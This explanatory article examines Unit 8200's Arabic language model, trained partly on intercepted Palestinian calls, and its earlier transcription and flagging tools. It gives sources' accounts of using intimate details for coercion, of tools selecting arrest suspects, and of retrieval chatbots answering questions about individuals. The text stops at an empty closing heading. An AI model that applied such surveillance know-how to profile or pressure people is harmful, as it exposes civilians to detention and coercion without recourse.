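# Unit 8200's Arabic language model trained on intercepted Palestinian communications

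## Surveillance of Palestinians and the army's earlier language tools

In March 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, the signals intelligence and cyber unit of Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. They reported that the unit was building a program like ChatGPT and training it on phone calls and text messages it had intercepted from Palestinians. The Guardian's account is *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the +972 Magazine version, gives more detail on the army's earlier tools.

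The program is a large language model, or LLM. Engineers train an LLM by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, adjusting its internal settings to improve its predictions. Once it predicts well, it can also answer questions, summarise and translate. Three Israeli security sources confirmed to the outlets that the army was building an LLM, and one put its training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from surveillance. The army's surveillance of Palestinians began long before the model, and it already had a set of narrower Arabic tools for analysing the communications it intercepted.

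### Unit 8200 and its access to Palestinian phones

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. It is the country's largest signals intelligence unit and works both abroad and in the Palestinian territories, according to The Guardian's 2014 interview *Israel’s Unit 8200 refuseniks*. The Forward's *Israel Unit Boots Veterans Who Refused To Spy on Palestinians* lists Iran and hostile Arab states among the unit's other targets. Most of its soldiers are in their early twenties, and many later work in Israel's technology industry.

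Unit 8200's access to Palestinian calls follows largely from Israel's control of the territory and its telecommunications. Israel has ruled the West Bank through its army since 1967. The Oslo II agreement of 1995 let Palestinians run their own telephone companies, but those companies need Israeli consent for the radio frequencies they use and the equipment they import, and much of their traffic to the outside world travels over Israeli networks. Gaza's cables also run through Israel, which kept that control after it withdrew its settlers and garrisons in 2005. An army with this control can collect a great deal from infrastructure in its own country. +972 Magazine did not report where on the network Unit 8200 intercepts calls, so these facts suggest broad access but don't show how the unit collects them.

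Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the army's digital tools for predicting threats and choosing targets in Gaza apparently rely on systematic surveillance of every Palestinian resident there, including data from before the war began in October 2023. The organisation could not document when and where the army used the tools.

### What the unit's veterans said in 2014

The best inside evidence on whom Unit 8200 listens to comes from forty-three of its reservists and former soldiers. In September 2014 they wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the army and of military intelligence, saying they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians but were willing to keep serving against the unit's other targets. Ten of them were officers, by The Forward's count. Combat troops had sent letters of refusal before, according to the introduction to the Institute for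 Palestine Studies' *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu*, but reservists of this unit never had.

The signatories wrote that Palestinians under military rule were "completely exposed to espionage and surveillance by Israeli intelligence", in a passage that Portside reproduced. According to a press report from the time in the CIA's online archive, they said surveillance of Israeli citizens, by contrast, was strictly limited.

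In *Intel troops*, Levy interviewed six of the signatories for the Israeli news site Ynet. They said that a significant portion of the people they monitored were civilians uninvolved in any military activity, who interested the intelligence services for other reasons. One of the six, N., was an Arabic translator at the base responsible for the Palestinians. She said that soldiers there had instructions to write down any "juicy" detail: money trouble, sexual orientation, a serious illness in the family, or a need for medical treatment. The aim was to find people whom Israel could pressure into informing. N. recalled a recording in which an Israeli security official, trying to recruit a Palestinian, brought up the cancer of the man's brother-in-law and then mentioned that Israel had good hospitals. Trainees memorized the various Arabic words for a gay man.

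Other signatories complained about work that they thought had little to do with security. One described a project whose results went almost directly to politicians, bypassing the rest of the defence establishment. Several said that soldiers shared private family photographs and recordings of phone sex for fun, and that commanders knew. N. also told Levy about a strike in Gaza that killed a child. She was the unit's representative at a field division at the time, and she and her colleagues had mistaken the child, who was near a weapons store, for their target. They saw their mistake on the screen after the strike.

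The army said it had no record of the violations described in the letter, according to DW's *Israeli elite unit soldiers condemn army abuses* (2014). In a statement quoted by The Forward, the army's chief spokesman, Brigadier General Moti Almoz, accused the signatories of exploiting their service to make a political point, and promised disciplinary action. In January 2015 the unit's commander dismissed all forty-three, telling them they had "crossed a red line". They answered in The Irish Times that the army had ignored the moral issues they raised.

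"No record" is a weak denial because soldiers had little reason to record these practices. The signatories were anonymous to the public, but Levy reported that their letter to the army gave their full names and ranks. Their commanders therefore knew who was making the charges, which counts in the signatories' favour. Some of the stories were second-hand, though, and all date from before September 2014, in one case from as early as the Gaza war of 2008. The stories are good evidence that the unit collected intimate facts about people it did not suspect of violence, but only more recent witnesses could say whether it still does so in the same way.

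### Administrative detention

Israel can use intercepted calls as secret evidence for administrative detention, which is imprisonment without charge or trial to prevent a future offence. An order typically lasts six months and can be renewed any number of times, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). Detainees and their lawyers may not see the secret evidence, according to Addameer (2018), a Palestinian prisoners' rights group. If a case depends on a misheard or mistranslated call, the detainee therefore cannot check the transcript for the mistake. Several of +972 Magazine's sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough for an order.

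At the start of December 2026, Israeli prisons held roughly 9,100 people whom Palestinian prisoners' organisations count as prisoners and detainees of the conflict. About a third of them, 2,987, were administrative detainees. The Palestinian news agency Safa reported the organisations' statement in *ارتفاع أعداد الأسرى في سجون الاحتلال إلى 9100 بينهم 79 أسيرة* (2026). The figures exclude Gazans held in the army's own camps.

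The number of Palestinians in administrative detention has come down a little but remains very high by past standards. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, uses army and prison service figures to report 495 detainees at the end of 2021 and 1,310 at the end of September 2023, a week before the Hamas attack of 7 October. By the end of that year there were 3,242. HaMoked, another Israeli rights group, cites prison service data in *11,040 "Security" Inmates Are Held In Prisons Inside Israel* that put the total at 3,577 in September 2025. WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency, reported more than 3,532 at the beginning of April 2026.

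Violence and policy change the number of detainees a great deal on their own, so this curve can't isolate the effect of new technology. The count had more than doubled before the war started, and it had jumped in earlier periods without language software. B'Tselem's series shows 1,794 detainees in November 1989, during the first Palestinian uprising, and a rise from 12 in December 2000 to 960 two years later, during the second.

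### From recorded speech to Hebrew text

In the unit that the 2014 veterans described, somebody who knew Arabic had to listen to a call before anyone else could use it. That person had to know the regional dialects people speak at home and on the phone, which differ widely from the standard Arabic of news, books and official documents. "What do you want?" is *madha turid* in standard Arabic and *shu biddak* in Palestinian speech, with no word in common. The dialects have no fixed spelling, and some of their expressions badly mislead outsiders. *Tu'burni*, literally "may you bury me", is an endearment in parts of the Levant. A program trained mostly on newspapers will struggle with everyday conversation. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Guardian's report, named Palestinian and Lebanese among the dialects that matter to Unit 8200.

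Before the model, Unit 8200 had smaller language models that transcribe intercepted Palestinian conversations, translate them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew, classify them and make them searchable by keyword. +972 Magazine reported these functions but not how the army built or connected the tools, so the description that follows is based on how such software is usually built and connected.

For a call between two people in Nablus, a speech recogniser first turns the sound into written Arabic. This is probably the hardest step when the line is bad and the speakers talk over each other, and its mistakes carry through to every later step. A translation program then turns the transcript into Hebrew, and a classifier labels the result, for example with a subject or a score for how closely it resembles texts that analysts have already marked as interesting. Because the call is now text, an analyst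 can search for a surname or street name and find every stored conversation that contains it. Previously, someone would have had to listen to the recordings or rely on another person's notes. The search matches words regardless of their meaning, so an analyst looking for talk of burials would also get endearments that mention burial.

The tools save time, but their bigger effect was to let more people read the intercepts. According to +972 Magazine, they made raw intelligence more accessible above all to the army's West Bank division. Commanders there who knew no Arabic used to depend on Unit 8200's language centres for material. They can now read the intercepts directly in Hebrew and choose "suspects" from a list that keeps growing in every Palestinian town and village. Intelligence sources told the magazine that this has made arrests much more frequent.

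Human translation was slow, but it put an Arabic speaker between the recording and the officer ordering the arrest. A translator can hear that a threat is a joke, or that two brothers are quarrelling about a car. An officer reading a machine translation into Hebrew has only the words, and cannot check them against the recording without knowing Arabic. Human staff also make mistakes, as N.'s story of the child in Gaza shows, but the army still needs something to replace the translator's judgement. +972 Magazine did not report how the army checks the translations or how often they are wrong.

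### Tools that flag people

Two sources told +972 Magazine that, besides making calls readable, the smaller language models help the army find Palestinians who voice anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Such anger is very different from a desire to attack, and it is common among people who live under the occupation, so a filter that catches it will flag many people who are not planning an attack.

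One source described a model then in use that scanned data for people whose words indicated "troublemaking". The source said the army had also used such models to predict which Palestinians were likely to throw stones at soldiers during operations meant to "demonstrate presence". In these operations, soldiers enter a West Bank town or village and go door to door along a street, making arrests and intimidating residents.

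These claims rest on anonymous sources, and those about the "troublemaking" and stone-throwing tools rest on a single one. The magazine cited no document or named officer for either tool. The word-flagging tool is easy to believe, because any competent programmer could build a crude version from a list of words. Predicting who will throw stones is a much stronger claim. The software would have to predict people's actions from what they say, presumably by learning from people who had thrown stones before. The source's account doesn't include what examples the army used or how often the predictions came true, so even if the tool exists, it might not be accurate.

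The army's spokesperson would not answer the outlets' specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the information, and neither confirmed nor denied that the tools exist. The spokesperson said only that professionals lead a "rigorous process" for any use of technology.

The sources describe the smaller language models as tools for narrow tasks. An officer can use them to search for a word or read a translated call, but cannot ask in plain Hebrew whether two men have ever met and get an answer drawn from thousands of conversations. According to +972 Magazine, the army was now training the new model on its archive of millions of intercepted conversations, which it had not done with the smaller ones.

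## How the model was built, 2022 to 2024

Most public knowledge of how the army built the model comes from Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an Israeli intelligence officer. In a 2024 talk at DefenseML, a conference in Tel Aviv, he introduced himself as the project's leader. The talk drew little notice until +972 Magazine quoted it in March 2025.

Sayedoff is a stronger witness than the anonymous sources because he spoke under his own name, before reporters had written about the project and before the army refused to discuss it. But he was a project leader presenting his own work and had an obvious reason to make it sound big, so his timeline is probably more reliable than his superlatives.

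### The team set up after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Sayedoff, the army then set up a dedicated intelligence team to work out how it could use generative AI. He recalled that the team's first reaction was "now we'll replace all intelligence officers with [AI] agents". An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, reading the results and choosing what to look up next. In Sayedoff's account, the team's idea was that the agents would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict who the next terrorist would be.

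The technology of the time was far from able to do this. The first version of ChatGPT could take in only a few thousand words at once, about the length of a handful of phone calls. The team made little progress at first for two more basic reasons. It couldn't obtain the model behind ChatGPT, and the models it could obtain could not process the Arabic that Palestinians speak.

### OpenAI's refusal and the Azure route

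+972 Magazine reported that OpenAI rejected Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model and refused to let the unit build the model into the unit's internal, offline system. The magazine named no source for the refusal, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Intelligence agencies keep secret material on networks with no outside connection. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so an analyst who pasted in an intercepted call would be sending it to a foreign company. Ori Goshen, co-founder and co-chief executive of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, told the magazine that a security agency cannot use such a service and has to run AI on its own closed system. Britain's intelligence agencies are also developing their own LLMs, and the CIA has built a ChatGPT-like tool, though for analysing open sources.

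To run OpenAI's model offline, Unit 8200 would have needed its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI would have had two reasons to refuse, each sufficient on its own. It guards its weights closely because anyone who has them can run the model without the company. Its terms also barred military use until early 2024, when it began to allow some national security uses, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

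The army later bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft anyway. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* drew on commercial records from Israel's Defence Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. It reported that dozens of army units, including Unit 8200, had bought services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and that Microsoft had given the military extensive access to GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT. An AP report carried by Fortune (2025) also found that the army was buying OpenAI's models through Azure. By March 2024, the army's use of commercial AI products had grown to nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The size of the increase may partly reflect a very low starting point.

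OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with Israel's military. This is consistent with the army using OpenAI's models, because Microsoft sold them. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, according to Fortune. In September 2025, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted calls on Azure, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Defence Ministry.

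When the army bought GPT-4 through Azure, the weights stayed with Microsoft and OpenAI, so the army still did not have what OpenAI had refused. It could only send text in and get answers back. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that he used Azure to search large collections of text, for example to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, according to The Korea Times (2025). The AP's data also showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools but did not specify which OpenAI models the army used. None of this is evidence that the Arabic model contains OpenAI's technology.

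The army also kept looking for commercial help elsewhere. In November 2024 a Google employee requested access to Gemini, Google's model, for the Israeli military, which wanted to develop its own assistant for processing documents and audio. Common Dreams quoted this from a journalist's account of internal documents. The assistant may have been unrelated to Unit 8200's project.

### Why public models struggled with spoken Arabic

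Sayedoff said the language models available to his team could process only standard Arabic. The Military Intelligence Directorate concluded that it needed its own model, based, in his words, "on the dialects that hate us".

The hostility in that phrase is his, but researchers describe the same technical problem. *The Landscape of Arabic Large Language Models*, a survey in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, explains that models struggle with the dialects because they learn mainly from standard Arabic. Developers train them on web pages, Wikipedia, books and news, and add text translated from English because even standard Arabic is scarce online. Little of this resembles a private phone call. *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition* (2025), from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi that specialises in AI, points out that people mostly speak the dialects and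 seldom write them. MBZUAI researcher Hawau Olamide Toyin noted that speech differs even from one emirate to the next.

Even well-funded developers still face this shortage. *Jais 2* (2026) describes an open Arabic model from MBZUAI and two companies, Inception and Cerebras. Its developers gathered 624 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Arabic. Their curated collection of dialect text had about 600 million tokens, roughly a thousandth as many, and was mostly Moroccan, Egyptian, Gulf and Iraqi. Their general web text must contain more dialect, but probably little Palestinian conversation.

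Public resources for Palestinian Arabic are tiny. In *AMIYA Shared Task*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2026) report on a competition they ran to improve language models in five national varieties of Arabic, including Palestinian. The material they supplied included a Palestinian dictionary of 36,000 entries and about 10,000 Palestinian tweets. A native speaker of Levantine Arabic rated the resulting systems. The best Palestinian one averaged 1.61 out of 3 for doing what the user asked, where 1 means not at all and 2 means half or part of it. These were small open models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models on the market perform.

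The best models have improved a great deal. For *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), native speakers from 13 Arab countries wrote the same short dialogues in standard Arabic and in their own dialect. Models then had to choose the culturally fitting reply from three options. GPT-5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, got 94.8% right in dialect and 94.3% in standard Arabic. Small open models did worse, and most scored a few points lower in dialect than in standard Arabic. Llama 3.1 8B got 41% right in dialect, where guessing would get 33%.

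Language models still have difficulty writing in a chosen Arabic dialect. When Al Kautsar and colleagues asked GPT-5 to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, an automatic language identifier classified only 45% of its replies as that dialect. This matters for a chatbot used in Ramallah but hardly at all for an Israeli analyst, who needs a model to understand Arabic and can read its answers in Hebrew.

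Speech models show a similar split between the best and the rest. On *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding in more than 100 languages and dialects, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% on Iraqi Arabic and on Najdi, a Saudi dialect, while open models had difficulty reaching 60% on either. GPT-Audio scored 88% in standard Arabic but 34% in Moroccan.

Sayedoff's complaint was reasonable in 2023 but no longer applies to the leading models. Companies don't release the weights of those models, though, so an agency that insists on working offline still can't install them without a special arrangement. Otherwise it has to choose among open models, and the small ones these researchers tested remain much weaker in dialect.

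### Reservists from technology companies

The project began before the Gaza war but lacked specialists until after 7 October 2023, when Israel called up large numbers of reservists, including some who built language models for a living. +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200 sought out Israelis with this expertise who worked at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. One security source said they brought knowledge previously "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". The New York Times reported in April 2025 that the unit had set up an innovation hub, known as "The Studio", that matched experts with AI projects.

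Published research explains how LLMs work in general, but much of the skill in building a large one comes from practice. Engineers have to clean huge amounts of text, divide the work among many chips, and notice when an expensive training run is going wrong. Someone who has done this at Google can save a new team months of failed attempts.

Google replied that it has employees who do reserve duty in various countries and that their work there "is not connected to Google". Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. Goshen confirmed that AI21 Labs employees had taken part in the project during their reserve duty, making him the second named person, after Sayedoff, to confirm an important part of the story. The employees' expertise was useful to the army whether or not their employers had agreed to share it, but the magazine did not report that AI21 Labs or any of the other companies supplied code,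 computing power or a model for the project.

### What a casual phone call teaches a model

The reservists could bring skill, but training the model also required a large amount of conversational Arabic, which Unit 8200 had in its archive. A source told +972 Magazine that transcripts of conversations and WhatsApp chats do not exist online in the quantity needed to train such a model.

Most of that archive is of no interest to an intelligence officer. A security source gave the example of a caller telling someone to come out because they are waiting outside the school. The source called this a casual conversation, but "gold" for a model.

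Suppose the caller said *itla', ana bastannak barra 'ind il-madrase* ("come out, I'm waiting for you outside by the school"). The source gave only the gist of the call, so this wording and the numbers below are invented. During training, the model receives everything up to *'ind*, "by", and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Say it gives *il-madrase*, "the school", a probability of 2%. Engineers measure the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, here −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. The training software calculates how each of the model's weights affected that error and adjusts them slightly to reduce it. If the probability later rises to 5%, the error falls to about 3.0. The software repeats this process at every position in the call, and then in millions of other texts.

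Even this short sentence contains much that is specific to Palestinian Arabic. *Bastannak* starts with the *b-* that marks the present tense in the dialect, while a newspaper would use the unrelated word *antaziruka*. "Outside" is *barra* instead of *fi al-kharij*. From many such calls the model also learns how people greet each other, break off, change the subject and refer to things they both already know about. Nobody has to mark a call as important, because the correct answer at each step is the next word the person said. Calls about everyday matters, such as a lift home, are as useful for this training as calls about weapons, and there are far more of them.

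Training on ordinary conversations also helps the model recognize normal speech. A model trained only on suspects' calls would have encountered "I'm waiting for you outside" mostly among people the army was watching, and might associate the phrase with them. Using everyone's calls avoids this, but this means using the private conversations of people suspected of nothing, which is the main privacy objection to the project.

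Recorded calls must be transcribed before a model of this kind can learn from them. The army probably used its smaller language models to do this, in which case those models' mistakes went into the training data. If a recogniser regularly confused two words, the new model would learn to confuse them too. Text messages don't need transcription, but their spelling is inconsistent.

### A hundred billion words

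Sayedoff said his team wanted "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic" and spoke of "psychotic amounts" of intelligence information. The only specific figure, 100 billion words, comes from an anonymous source. +972 Magazine wrote that the words came "in part" from surveillance of Palestinians, and elsewhere that the army was using "millions" of conversations.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why "in part" matters. Assume that an average call contains 500 words, or between three and four minutes of talk:

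| Assumed number of calls | Words at 500 per call | Share of 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 billion | 5% |
| 200 million | 100 billion | 100% |

Two hundred million calls would be about 36 for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. An agency that intercepts calls in bulk could collect that many, but few people would describe 200 million conversations as "millions". For 10 million conversations to supply all 100 billion words, each would need to average 10,000 words, which is more than an hour of speech. Some could be that long if a "conversation" means a whole WhatsApp thread.

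A large part of the data probably came from sources other than Palestinians' private communications. "All the data" that Israel has in Arabic could include intercepts from other countries, captured documents, news and social media. The army has published no breakdown, and the share from Palestinians' private communications could be small or very large.

Even a small share would be unusually large by public standards. Five billion words of conversation would be at least eight times the curated dialect text in *Jais 2*. An experiment also suggests that such data helps. MBZUAI researchers trained one version of a speech recogniser on standard Arabic alone and another on standard Arabic plus dialects. The second did 4% better on an Egyptian test, with a smaller gain on Moroccan, and did no worse on standard Arabic.

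### From scratch, or on top of an existing model

Engineers can build a language model in two ways. They can train one from scratch, starting with random weights, in which case the model has to learn everything from the text they supply, including grammar, general knowledge and any reasoning ability. Or they can download an open model, whose developer has published the weights, and continue training it to predict the next word in new text. An open model can run on a closed network without anyone's permission, so OpenAI's refusal would not have prevented Unit 8200 from using one.

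Jais 2 shows how much data and computing the first route requires. Besides the 624 billion Arabic tokens, its developers used 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and computer code, and ran the training on up to 64 specialised Cerebras computers. One hundred billion words of Arabic would be a substantial contribution to such a model but little to train on alone, especially if much of the text was small talk.

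After the main run, the same project's developers trained the model further, making two passes through a mix of half new material and half text repeated from the original data. Repeating old text helps keep a model from forgetting what it has learned. For Unit 8200, the equivalent would be to take a model that already had general knowledge and some standard Arabic, and train it on Palestinian conversations. Whichever route engineers take, they then need another stage to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. For this stage, the Jais 2 team used more than 20 million examples of instructions with suitable responses.

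Other developers have favoured the cheaper method. Robinson and colleagues included a track for models trained from scratch in their competition, but none of the six teams entered it. The team with the best overall results trained 12 existing models further on dialect text and instructions, then kept the ones that did best. However, these were academic groups with small budgets, and an army at war may be willing to spend far more.

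The published accounts don't establish whether Unit 8200 trained its model from scratch or further trained an existing one. Sayedoff's statement that the directorate needed its own program fits both methods, as does the figure of 100 billion words. The army was still training the model in the second half of 2024, about a year after the reservists arrived, but preparing the transcripts could have taken much of that time with either method. Further training seems more likely because it requires much less training than starting from scratch.

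## What the model is for and whether it is in use

The outlets' sources said a key benefit of the model would be its ability to quickly work through large amounts of surveillance material and "answer questions" about specific individuals. This is the clearest statement of purpose in +972 Magazine from people who knew the project, and it describes what the model would do once it was ready.

### What the sources said and what the reporters inferred

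Ori Goshen of AI21 Labs told the magazine that intelligence agencies could use LLMs to generate lists of "suspects" for arrest, but he thought their main attraction was bringing together facts scattered across many sources. Instead of using "primitive search tools", an officer could ask a chatbot whether two people had ever met, or whether a person had ever committed a particular act. Goshen's employees had worked on the project as reservists, so he may have known a lot about it. But he was describing what LLMs could do for intelligence agencies in general, and did not say that Unit 8200's model could do any of these things.

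The reporters inferred from the army's use of its smaller language models that this model would probably expand the "incrimination and arrest" of Palestinians. Several intelligence sources similarly predicted that new AI tools in general would help Israel find incriminating information on many more people. The prediction is reasonable, since the magazine's sources said the smaller models had already made arrests more frequent, but nobody told the magazine that this model had led to an arrest.

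One intelligence source, who had followed the army's language models closely for years, said AI and enough data made it possible to go well beyond stopping attacks, for example by tracking human rights activists or monitoring Palestinian construction in Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control. This was also a comment about AI in general. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at Oxford, said an analyst with a tool like ChatGPT might detect threats that people would miss.

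### Why the chatbot needs records as well as a model

Training alone would not make a model reliable at determining whether two people have met. A model learns patterns that recur across many texts, such as the ways people arrange to see each other, and may memorise a passage that appears many times. But a detail from a single call between two men in Jenin will probably have little effect on its weights, and the weights will contain no information about calls made after training ended. A checkpoint log or a photograph can also show a meeting that nobody mentioned on the phone.

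The remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up stored records and gives them to the model with the question. +972 Magazine did not describe how the army's chatbot does this, so the steps here are the usual ones and the example is invented.

An analyst types, in Hebrew, "Have Khaled and Samir ever met?" The software first has to establish which Khaled and which Samir, perhaps by linking each name to a phone number. Then it searches the records connected with both men. A keyword search for "met" would miss a call in which Khaled says "I'll be at your uncle's at eight". To find calls like this, engineers use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The software makes one for the question and one for each record, then compares them with a formula called cosine similarity:

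similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a record. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question is (0.8, 0.6), the call about the uncle's house is (0.6, 0.8), and a call about the price of flour is (−0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the similarity is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. The call about the uncle's house scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the one about flour scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

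The software puts the best-scoring records, say the top 20, into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. Training on spoken Arabic helps the model recognise that "I'll be at your uncle's" arranges a meeting, even if Khaled says it in dialect over a bad line and the transcript has two words wrong. The program that makes the embeddings must also handle dialect, or the right call may never reach the model.

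An analyst can check a "yes" from such a system more easily than a "no". If the chatbot answers yes and names the call, the analyst can read the transcript and notice, for instance, that Khaled only planned to come. A "no" may mean only that the chatbot failed to find the right record among millions. Goshen's other example, whether somebody ever committed a particular act, has the same weakness, and the stakes are higher because the records may contain only what other people said about that person.

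### Two accounts of whether the army uses it

In March 2025, +972 Magazine reported that the army was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and that it was unclear whether the army had deployed it. But a month later, the New York Times article *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025) reported that Israeli officers had created the model in the first months of the war, which began in October 2023, and that a chatbot built on it was in use by September 2024. The article drew on interviews with nine American and Israeli officials, according to *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, a summary on Ynetnews, the English site of the Israeli outlet Ynet.

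The two accounts of whether the model is in use do not contradict each other. The magazine called this "unclear" because its reporters could not establish whether the army was using the model, and the Times found officers who said it was. In a secretive unit, the people who know how a model was trained may not know who is using it. A small group of analysts could also have had the chatbot for months before the army offered it to anyone else.

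The training dates are harder to reconcile, but both accounts could be right about these too. Developers rarely stop training when a model first becomes usable. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times while people kept using it. Unit 8200 could have built a first version by early 2024, put a chatbot on top of it, and spent the rest of the year training a better one on more conversations.

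The two newsrooms may also have been describing different models. This seems less likely, because both described an Arabic LLM from Unit 8200 and reported that reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft had helped the unit. But neither gave a name or version number that would show whether it was the same model.

If the Times's date is right, it suggests that the army built the model by training an open one further. The specialists arrived only after 7 October, which left enough time for that but very little to train a large model from scratch. In March 2026, Ynetnews' *The first AI war* called open models such as Meta's Llama the leading way for Israel to avoid AI companies' restrictions on military use. The article did not mention the Arabic model, so it is evidence only about the method in general.

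Most likely, analysts were using an early version by September 2024 while engineers continued to train the model. The evidence that the model was in use still comes from anonymous officials who spoke to one newspaper, and later coverage has added little. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) drew on +972 Magazine's report to describe the model, and Ynetnews summarised the Times without confirming the story independently. In September 2026, after a film had revived the argument about the army's use of AI in Gaza, *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט* (בן קימון, 2026) still relied on the Times for an account of Unit 8200's AI work.

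Some more general evidence from 2026 suggests that Israel has kept building its own AI systems. Omer Benjakob, who covers cybersecurity for Haaretz, said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026) that Israel was probably much further along than the United States in developing independent military AI. He did not discuss the Arabic model. There appears to be no public first-hand report from 2026 on whether Unit 8200 still uses the model or has replaced it.

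### The killing of Nasrallah and the chatbot's mistakes

The Times tied the chatbot to only one specific task. In September 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. Frenkel and Odenheimer reported that the chatbot then analysed reactions across the Arabic-speaking world, distinguishing between dialects. This task did not involve Palestinian suspects.

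Dialect is useful here because people posting online often don't say where they are from. An Israeli analyst would interpret a post mourning Nasrallah differently if it came from southern Lebanon rather than Morocco, and word choice can help show where it was written from. A model that has learned many dialects could sort thousands of posts by probable origin and mood in the time an analyst would need to read a few dozen. The result would describe people who write online, who may not be typical of their countries.

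Errors also matter less when the model summarises the mood of a crowd than when it answers a question about one person. If it misreads 5% of 10,000 posts more or less at random, the overall picture will hardly change, whereas an answer about a man from Hebron may be wrong because the model misread a single important message. The Nasrallah example therefore shows that officers found the chatbot good enough for broad analysis, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot can do the work on individuals that +972 Magazine's sources had in mind.

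Officers also connected the chatbot to multimedia databases so analysts could run complex searches across images and videos. This is the best public evidence that the chatbot uses retrieval. It also explains a mistake the Times reported, in which the chatbot returned photos of pipes when the analyst wanted guns. Presumably the photos were real and the search picked the wrong ones, since a pipe and a gun barrel are both long metal tubes and image search, like text search, ranks items by resemblance. An analyst would notice this mistake at a glance, but would find it much harder to spot a wrong sentence about what someone said on the phone.

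The chatbot also sometimes failed to recognise modern slang and English words written in Arabic letters. For example, Palestinians use *blok* both for blocking someone on an app and for a concrete building block, and a model trained on only one meaning will misread the other. Slang changes, so a model trained on decades of old calls will keep missing new terms unless engineers add recent calls. Intelligence officers who specialised in the dialects had to correct the chatbot's work.

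Even so, the officers told the Times that the chatbot had made research and analysis considerably faster. This is believable, since checking a draft or search results usually takes less time than starting from nothing. But the published accounts don't give an error rate or estimate the time saved after corrections. It would also help to know whether analysts always had a dialect specialist available or only called one when an answer looked strange.

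### Genie, the army's other chatbot

In April 2025, the same month as the Times report, the army showed reporters a chatbot called Genie. It is easy to confuse with Unit 8200's chatbot because both answer free-form questions from secret databases. Wullman described how Genie works in *Like ChatGPT, only secret*. A team known as the Text Factory built it inside Matzpen, a software unit of the C4I and Cyber Defence Directorate, which runs the army's communications and computing.

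| | Unit 8200's model and chatbot | Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Military Intelligence Directorate | C4I and Cyber Defence Directorate |
| Data | Arabic text, partly from intercepted calls and messages; databases of images and video | The army's operational records |
| Method | A model trained on spoken Arabic and connected to databases | Existing open models with retrieval |
| Users | Intelligence analysts | Commanders and staff in command centres |

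The head of the Text Factory, Captain D., gave the example of a commander who wants to know which unit first raided Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and would otherwise have to search several separate systems. Such questions are about the army's own actions, and the reports that answer them are presumably in written Hebrew, which existing models handle far better than a phone call in Palestinian dialect. That is probably why the C4I directorate could avoid the cost of training a model, which Wullman put at billions, while Unit 8200 felt it needed its own.

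Captain D. said that Genie answers only from approved sources and gives references. Its developers called it a trial version that commanders should not yet fully trust for decisions. By March 2026, according to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, the army had built Genie into its core command systems during the war with Iran, and the chatbot was advising commanders on how to manage combat. By then Genie had moved into Bina, an AI division that the C4I directorate set up in a reorganisation at the end of 2025.

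The army is now connecting some systems that used to keep operational and intelligence data apart. Colonel Rotem Bashi, Matzpen's commander, said his unit had linked its command system, Maestro, to Panorama, an Intelligence Directorate system that shows what intelligence the army is collecting. A future version of Genie might draw on Unit 8200's translations or even on its model. Bashi did not say Genie does either, so the army's openness about Genie is not evidence of how widely it uses the Arabic model.

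### The archive of calls on Microsoft's cloud

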